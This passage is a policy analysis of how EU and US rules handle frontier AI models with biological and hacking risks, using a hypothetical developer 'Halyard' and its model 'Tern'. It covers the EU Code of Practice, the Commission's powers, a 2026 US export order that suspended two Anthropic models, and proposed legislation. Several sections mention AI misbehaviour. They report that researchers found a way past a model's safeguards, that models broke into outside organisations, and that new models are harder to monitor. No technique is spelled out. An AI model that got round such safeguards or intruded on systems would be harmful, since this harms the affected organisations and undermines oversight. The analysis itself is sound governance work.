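A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment before proceeding. It must also keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it, as necessary. This if-then commitment covers development as well as release. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, but it is still committed to the Code's version because it has signed the Code. Anthropic also decides which risks are acceptable, so this commitment may be less demanding than the promise it dropped.

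Crossing a tier does not by itself prevent a launch. Halyard could find that Tern had crossed one, add classifiers and user vetting, and conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable. The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attacks and suit the way Halyard releases the model. These requirements should make releasing downloadable weights much harder to justify.

The security rules don't require a company to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little by stealing it, but a model could be weaker overall and still be better at biology. The exemption should apply only if the downloadable model is at least as capable in the dangerous area.

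### Outside evaluators and the model report

Independent outside evaluators must normally test a model before release. Under an appendix to the Code, a company is exempt if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if the company searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning these versions produce. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless publication would materially increase the risk. A company could plausibly argue that many biological findings meet this exception.

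The results go into a Model Report, which the AI Office must normally receive by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, Halyard would have to justify its view that Tern's risks were acceptable, explain its safety margin and describe what would make the justification fail. The report would also include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report.

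The AI Office would therefore learn of Halyard's precautionary finding, whereas California's law does not ensure that the state would. The office could also read the evidence without the redactions Halyard would make in a public system card, except where national security law requires a company to withhold material. An American company might be unable to share the results of a classified biological test with the office, even if the test was the main reason for its finding.

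Halyard does not need the AI Office's approval to launch. It could send the report and release Tern on the same day, and the regulator would then be checking for mistakes while people were already using the model or downloading its weights.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
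|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Unlike in California, theft of Tern's weights would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. Misuse that the police stopped in time might go unreported, as in California, but under the Code a near miss may be a reason to update the Model Report, so the AI Office should eventually hear about it.

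### Who signed

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, which is notable because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of the strongest downloadable models.

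A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act. Meta has the same duties as OpenAI, but it must show that it has met them by other adequate means. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, likewise describes the choice as signing the Code or complying with its three chapters another way. A company that chose its own method would have to persuade the AI Office that the method was good enough, without an agreed procedure to cite.

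Signing has limited legal value too. Samwald and colleagues write that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, but it can fine the company only for breaking the Act. If Halyard signed the Code and then ignored its own tiers, the Commission would need to show that Halyard had failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk. The broken commitment would presumably be strong evidence of that.

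### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act set out its main powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so | It must consult the board of member states; a check on compliance also requires that the information already gathered is insufficient |
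| 93 | Request safeguards, or request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The request must be necessary and appropriate; for safeguards against systemic risk, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, and must have a chance to respond |

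A "request" under these articles is binding in practice, because the Commission can fine a company that ignores it. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission requests safeguards against systemic risk, but not before it asks a company to withdraw a model. A court would probably still expect good evidence before accepting a withdrawal as "necessary and appropriate".

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) lets the Commission ask for as much access to a model for testing as the company's own employees have, including to its weights and source code. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that Halyard wouldn't see which biological questions the evaluators asked. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Halyard can object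 to an expert who is not independent, but it can't choose or dismiss one.

The same regulation lets the Commission act before it has finished an investigation. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, for instance, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market, as long as the evidence appears to show a breach of the Act. This is the closest the EU comes to a power to stop a dangerous launch. The Commission would have to know about the danger before launch to use this power in time, but the full Model Report may arrive only on launch day. A company might also challenge the order in court, because the power appears in a procedural regulation and not in the Act's own list of measures.

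The fines are much larger than California's. Halyard, with revenue of $2 billion last year, could be fined up to $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. That is still only a third of the $180 million it would earn by launching 45 days early. Losing the European market could cost Halyard more than the fine. If a quarter of Tern's $4 million in daily income came from Europe, Halyard would lose $1 million a day, or $60 million after 60 days.

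Halyard would have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### How the Commission has used them

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it held with providers for a year before it could enforce the rules. According to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an official said in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information.

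According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* puts the number of companies at over 30, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) refers to "dozens". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv without naming the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

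In October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. All three are relevant to biological misuse, but the immediate concern was hacking. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, describes how the AI Office asked the two companies about incidents during the summer in which their models had broken into outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient.

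Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from development. If the exclusion is broad, a company could let its own researchers use a model with dangerous biological capabilities and have no duties to the AI Office until it decided to release the model.

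By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also wanted information about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. It had not publicly moved to withdraw a model or fine a developer. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups and supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell called on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, removal from the market and fines.

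### Developers still set the tiers

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It argues that setting the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a launch. That seems a little optimistic, because a signatory can update its framework and the Code doesn't clearly prevent a late change from applying to the next model. Halyard might raise its threshold from 15 points to 25 in the weeks before it releases Tern, as it could in California.

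This would be harder to get away with in Europe. Halyard would have to justify the new tier, explain the change in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The framework must also be at least "state-of-the-art". Since the AI Office holds the unredacted frameworks of all the signatories, it could ask why Halyard needed 25 points when similar companies managed with 15. Such comparisons could gradually produce the common minimum that companies have failed to agree on, but only if the AI Office is willing to treat an unusually weak tier as a breach of the Act.

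The Commission could instead write a single biological tier into the Code. There is probably too little evidence for that now, as Anterola and colleagues found when they tried to set a shared threshold. The Code's drafters recommended reviewing it about every two years, so a review would be due in 2027. By then the AI Office should have Model Reports showing which tiers companies use and which results they treat as reaching each tier.

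Checking those reports will take skilled people. The open letter warns that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and it calls for the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people at the Office worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. The Code's drafters had supported expanding the safety unit to 100, with 200 people implementing the Act overall. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for whistleblowers, which may help it decide what to investigate.

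### Why specialised biological models may fall outside

All of these duties apply only to general-purpose models, and the Act has no separate category for biological design tools.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues examine the problem in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026). ESM3 is a family of models that predict and design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, but the two larger ones are available only through a service that filters requests for safety.

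The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. They explain that models trained on language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Models that only play chess or simulate physical systems are outside the rules. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of "general-purpose" fairly well, and it spares many scientific models from rules that legislators wrote with systems like ChatGPT in mind.

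Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 can do many different tasks within biology and that the Act never says generality has to extend beyond one field. One recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. The Act's criteria for designating systemic-risk models also mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, which is good evidence that legislators were worried about models like ESM3. It is weaker evidence that the Act covers them, because the Commission can apply those criteria only to models that already qualify as general-purpose.

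Computing power is a further obstacle. ESM3's developer reported using 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train the largest version, about a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this figure to the smallest version, but that version has only a seventieth as many parameters and probably used fewer than the 10^23 operations set in the guidelines. The smallest version, which is the easiest to misuse, would therefore probably fail both parts of the Commission's test.

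It is uncertain how dangerous ESM3 is. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but their assessment is qualitative and they ran no experiments to test it. They also cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. This uncertainty is a reason to evaluate such models before restricting them. Under the Commission's reading, however, Article 55 does not require their developers to evaluate them.

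The Code does require signatories to consider other software that people might foreseeably connect to their models. If Tern could operate a protein design tool for a user who didn't understand it, Halyard would have to assess what Tern and the tool could do together. The rules still wouldn't cover an expert who used the same tool without Tern.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model and revise its guidelines accordingly. They also consider export controls and changes to other EU biotechnology rules. Designating ESM3 under the current Act would be quick but would depend on a broad reading of "general-purpose" that the Court of Justice might reject. Amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose would take longer but give the duty a much firmer legal basis. It would also raise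 the question of which capabilities should trigger the duty, a problem that proposals for specialised biological tools try to solve. Designation would come too late for the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.

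## The United States government and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, a United States government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every user within hours, although the country has no statute for forcing a company to withdraw a dangerous model. The European Commission has that power but has not publicly used it. The US order followed a finding about hacking, but it is a precedent for biology because officials would have much the same powers to choose from after an alarming biological finding.

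### Nineteen days without Fable 5

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to vetted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
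| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available to the public again |

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad, including foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays Bloomberg's account of the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by shutting off access for everyone.

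Commerce released Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the letter of 26 June did not mention Fable 5. Commerce knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. A regulator with a finding about biological weapons capability could make the same distinction and let vetted laboratories keep using a model while the public version was unavailable.

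### Two accounts of the finding

Both sides agree that Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that the government learned of it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

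David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, has given the fullest public version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the fault or withdraw the model. On his account, the export order was a last resort.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company wrote that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It understood that the bypass had exposed a few minor software flaws, all already known. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thought that narrower jailbreaks were unavoidable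 and that recalling models over them would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

Anthropic concedes slightly more in its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

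The public evidence favors Anthropic's side of this argument. The government has not published anything that would let outsiders check the claim about a cyber weapon, while Anthropic named the models it used for comparison. If Anthropic reports CAISI's view fairly, the government's own testers did not think the safeguards were weak. It is still unclear whether Anthropic refused to fix the fault. Four House members, two from each party, asked about this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). A refusal would help justify some action, though perhaps not one this broad.

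The disagreement was partly about the baseline for judging Fable 5's risk. Anthropic argued that Fable 5 added little because other models could do the same, which is the reasoning behind marginal-risk clauses. Halyard would make the same argument about Tern if Petrel's model gave similar biological help. The argument is a good one against restricting Tern alone, but a government that considered the help dangerous could restrict both models.

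### What Anthropic agreed to

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. The promises therefore have more force than CAISI's testing agreements, although they are vaguely worded and Commerce alone decides whether Anthropic has kept them.

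Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. However, the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic published four commitments, covering early access for government testers, faster sharing of information about jailbreaks, joint research and a common industry standard. It promised early access to models that materially advance capability "in areas relevant to national security", which surely include biological weapons. But this commitment covers only testing, and Anthropic did not say what it would do if the testers found something alarming.

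Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score how serious a jailbreak is. In the current draft, the score depends on how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A shared scale would have been useful in June, when the two sides could not agree on whether the problem was minor. The draft is designed for jailbreaks that help with hacking, and a biological version might need different weights. Anthropic's experts believe that a biological weapons project needs help over a long period, so the number of tasks a jailbreak works for should probably count for more in biology.

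### How an "is informed" letter works

Commerce used the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that it first enforced export controls on access to an AI model in June.

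Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cites. One concerns military-intelligence uses by parties from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter restricted nearly all foreign nationals and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models served. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The same section of the act requires consultation with other agencies and the public, and the House members asked whether Commerce had completed this first.

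### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of Fable 5's weights would probably qualify. An ordinary user never receives the weights, only answers to questions sent to Anthropic's computers.

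The *Harvard Law Review* essay gives several reasons to doubt that this is a release. In 2016, the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The rule on deemed exports covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes the object code that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

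Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained about Chinese companies doing this. But the regulations exclude object code even though people can, with considerable work, reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein raises another theory, that particular answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop controlled items. The letter, however, restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers.

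Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible on its face, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it "novel and uncertain". The sceptical view seems stronger for ordinary users. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. The House would have had little need for the bill if the law already covered them. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably gave the court less reason to settle the question.

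### The same power applied to biology

The government might be on firmer legal ground with a biological finding. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* explains that Commerce can privately require a licence for any activity it finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons. Commerce would therefore not have to stretch a rule about military intelligence. The theory about particular answers would also fit better, since detailed, unpublished help with a dangerous pathogen is closer to controlled technology than general access to a chatbot. Still, a trial showing that Tern might help novices would not show that any user was developing a weapon.

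An export order is poorly suited to biological risk because someone planning an attack may be American. Fable 5 became unavailable to Americans only because Anthropic could not check nationality. If Halyard verified its users' identities, it could comply with a similar order by cutting off foreigners and still offer Tern to everyone else. Better identity checks would therefore make an export order less protective against a domestic attacker. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that the June order did not stop an American from forwarding a model's answers to a foreigner.

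An order like this also excludes people who could help. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic's foreign researchers might have been needed to fix the problem. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it, and warns that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone relies on. Those institutes might have useful expertise when the finding is biological.

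### Other emergency powers

The government has other powers, but none was designed for stopping a dangerous AI model.

| Authority | What it is mainly for | Difficulty in using it to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Sanctions and other limits on dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency | Congress excluded "informational materials", which might include a model's answers |
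| Executive Order 13873 | Protecting American technology from foreign adversaries | It was designed for imports |
| International Traffic in Arms Regulations | Exports of weapons and military technical data | A general-purpose chatbot is not a military product |
| Defense Production Act | Securing goods, services and information for national defence | It mainly helps the government obtain things |
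| Federal purchasing rules | Choosing and excluding government suppliers | They do not affect sales to the public |

The emergency economic powers are broader than export law in that they can cover services. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so officials using these powers would not have to prove that anyone had received the underlying technology. But they would have to overcome the exclusion for informational materials, and the powers are still aimed mainly at foreigners.

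The Defense Production Act would be more useful for learning about a danger than for stopping it. A president could use it to demand companies' biological test results, as Biden did in 2023. The act also lets the government have its orders filled first and allocate goods and services. A lawyer could argue that allocating a service includes deciding who may not have it, but that would stretch a law intended to increase the supply of things the country needs. The act's advantage is that it applies whether or not the user is foreign.

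The government's use of its purchasing power has already led to one legal fight. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The dispute made it harder to believe that the export order issued four months later was only about safety.

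### A voluntary review before release

Executive Order 14409, which was intended as the gentler approach, followed Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed officials. Under the order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation.

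The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute argues that the Commerce letter, ten days later, imposed the mandatory approval that the order had disclaimed. The two are legally compatible, because the disclaimer limits only what that section authorises and Commerce acted under export law. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. In practice, though, a company could no longer rely on the review being voluntary.

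The Brennan Center asks what happens if the 30 days run out before the government finishes testing, or while the government and the developer still disagree. The developer could apparently release the model, but after June it would know that the government might respond with an export order.

OpenAI had to make a similar decision before the review existed. On 26 June it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as objecting to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

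Critics with quite different politics have called this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order in effect created mandatory advance approval. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes "a licensing system in disguise". The label seems fair for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor and delayed the launch until officials agreed. But under a normal licensing system, OpenAI would have known what standard it had to meet, how long the decision could take and how to appeal.

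### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework for these reviews by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework itself. A White House official said the government would not necessarily broadcast the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

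According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at a White House meeting then accepted the framework, but the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework.

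A dangerous-capability test is worth keeping secret because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and the questions themselves might help an attacker. But the administration could publish a deadline, a list of responsible officials and an appeals procedure without revealing anything about the test.

### Whether the review covers biology

Executive Order 14409 does not mention biological weapons. Its review covers only models with strong hacking ability, so it would exclude a specialised protein model with no such ability, and even a model that could guide a novice through building a biological weapon if it was mediocre at hacking. The most capable general-purpose models tend to be strong in both biology and hacking, so government testers may well receive a biologically dangerous model because of its hacking ability. They could then test its biological capabilities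 too, perhaps through CAISI's separate agreements, but the order doesn't require this.

OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for biology, but it cited the government's request, and no biological finding, when it explained the limited preview. There is no public evidence that the biological classification affected the release date.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order lays the foundation for a mandatory system because the government will have its own way to measure when a model becomes dangerous. Doing the same for biology would take more than changing the benchmark's subject, because biology has no test as direct as letting a model attack a simulated network and seeing whether it gets in.

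### The White House Accord

The next federal initiative does cover biology. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor should check them independently, and a board committee should oversee everyone and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

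Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

The administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, began work in October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December it met the companies and agreed the accord's first deadlines, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must have an internal monitoring team and an outside auditor by the end of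 the year, but faces no penalty for missing the date. CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) reports that the companies are also to publish a roadmap by then for technical controls in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January, and Stan also reports a January date for board reviews.

The accord goes further than the voluntary promises of 2023 because somebody outside the company will check its controls. But the accord, as reported, sets no biological threshold and doesn't specify what must happen after a bad result. An auditor could truthfully report that Halyard measures Tern's biological capability well, the board could learn that Tern is dangerous, and Halyard could still launch it. The roadmap could fill that gap by specifying which results require which safeguards.

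State law could give some of these promises legal force. If Halyard included the outside audit in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53 and then skipped the audit, the state Attorney General could seek a fine. A company could avoid this by leaving the audit out of its framework and mentioning it only at the White House.

### Bills in Congress

A draft House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would turn part of the later accord into law. The draft (Office of Representative Trahan, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026) has sections on CAISI, transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that it included mandatory independent audits of frontier developers. An audit required by statute would be much harder to drop than one promised to a president, but the law would still need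 a rule for what happens when the auditor finds a dangerous biological capability.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the FRONTIER Act and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the problems exposed in June. The center wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts, and perhaps a way for Congress to override the restriction. These protections would apply whichever legal authority the president used, so that a president who disliked the new procedure couldn't avoid them by going back to sending export letters.

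The Remote Access Security Act would bring remote use under export law, which would make an order like the one in June easier to defend in court. It would not by itself make Commerce publish a standard for such orders. If Congress passed it without requiring a fair procedure for issuing them, it would strengthen the power that critics consider arbitrary.

### Speed and fair procedure

The best argument for letting officials act quickly is that a serious failure may appear after launch, when delay is dangerous. If a tester found that users could get past Tern's biological safeguards, a public consultation would take months and would alert attackers that a weakness existed. The evidence might include intelligence that officials can't publish, and a fixed list of triggers might not cover the failure. Even Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Amodei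 had argued for such a power days before the letter arrived, provided that it relied on outside assessment and included protection against favouritism.

Acting quickly on weak evidence is also easier to justify if the restriction is short. In the earlier example, a regulator had to be 25% sure of the danger before withdrawing a popular model. If a two-week suspension does only a tenth as much harm as a permanent withdrawal, that threshold falls to about 3%. This assumes that the government can learn within two weeks whether it was right.

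The June order had no end date, and its harm went beyond lost sales. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), five Democratic senators warned that customers and allies may choose Chinese models if they cannot predict when an American one will become unavailable. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the order.

Unpredictable orders may also discourage people from sharing evidence. The government learned of the bypass from Amazon, and this led to the worldwide shutdown of a product from a company Amazon had invested in. The next researcher who finds a weakness may tell only the developer. This would be especially harmful in biology, where the government relies heavily on companies to disclose what their models can do and how people try to misuse them.

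Published standards would also help an honest government show that it acted fairly. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court when the order arrived, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated it. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. Commerce may still have acted purely for security reasons, but without a published standard it has no good way to prove that.

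The senators asked what standards the administration uses, who decides, whether a company receives notice and can submit technical evidence, and how it can appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. Addressing nearly all of these concerns would not have to delay an urgent order. A statute could let a named official suspend a model immediately for everyone, foreign or American, with a written finding. The company would receive the evidence within two days, through staff with security clearances if necessary. The suspension would end after 14 days unless a judge extended it, and the judge could examine classified evidence in private.

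The 14 days would have ended on June 26, the day Commerce eased the restriction on Mythos 5. Commerce would then have had to persuade a judge that the public still needed protection from Fable 5, even though other models could apparently do the same things. It might have lost, or it might have produced evidence that the public has never seen.

A biological case could be harder to settle in that time. Fourteen days may be enough to repair and test a faulty safeguard, since Anthropic had its new classifier ready in less than three weeks. But no laboratory trial of how much Tern helps a novice could finish before the hearing, and the judge might have only Halyard's range of −6 to +22 points. The statute could reasonably put the burden of proof on Halyard if the judge is deciding whether to require extra safeguards, and on the government if it wants to keep Tern off the market.

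## Trigger-and-response plans for biological design tools and DNA synthesis

In June 2026 the government and Anthropic had to argue about the evidence, the legal power and the right response at once, while the public was already using the model. If they had settled the response beforehand, they would have disputed only the evidence. Several biosecurity researchers want to settle responses in advance for biological design tools, which most rules for general-purpose models don't cover.

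The main plan of this kind comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), Berke, Haydon and colleagues apply the if-then idea to what they call biotools. They consider the risk threshold for each of several hazardous capabilities that a tool might gain, and map the capabilities to policy responses. Some of these responses are preparations that policymakers can make before any tool reaches a threshold. Including them is sensible, since Anthropic could act quickly on Claude Opus 4 only because it had already built the safeguards.

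Berke and colleagues argue that "no existing mechanism" ties guardrails to specific advances in these technologies, and that present rules do not allow a near-real-time response to a new hazard. The first claim looks right for a protein model from a university laboratory, but it is too strong if taken literally. OpenAI's framework ties safeguards to its High threshold, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to act when a risk becomes unacceptable. Both apply to general-purpose models, however, and the EU's code probably does not cover specialised tools.

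Participants at a workshop of about 25 experts, held alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris, strongly favoured frameworks that link concrete triggers to predefined responses, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. They also wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators, which is harder for biological design tools than for chatbots.

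### Why these tools are harder to govern than chatbots

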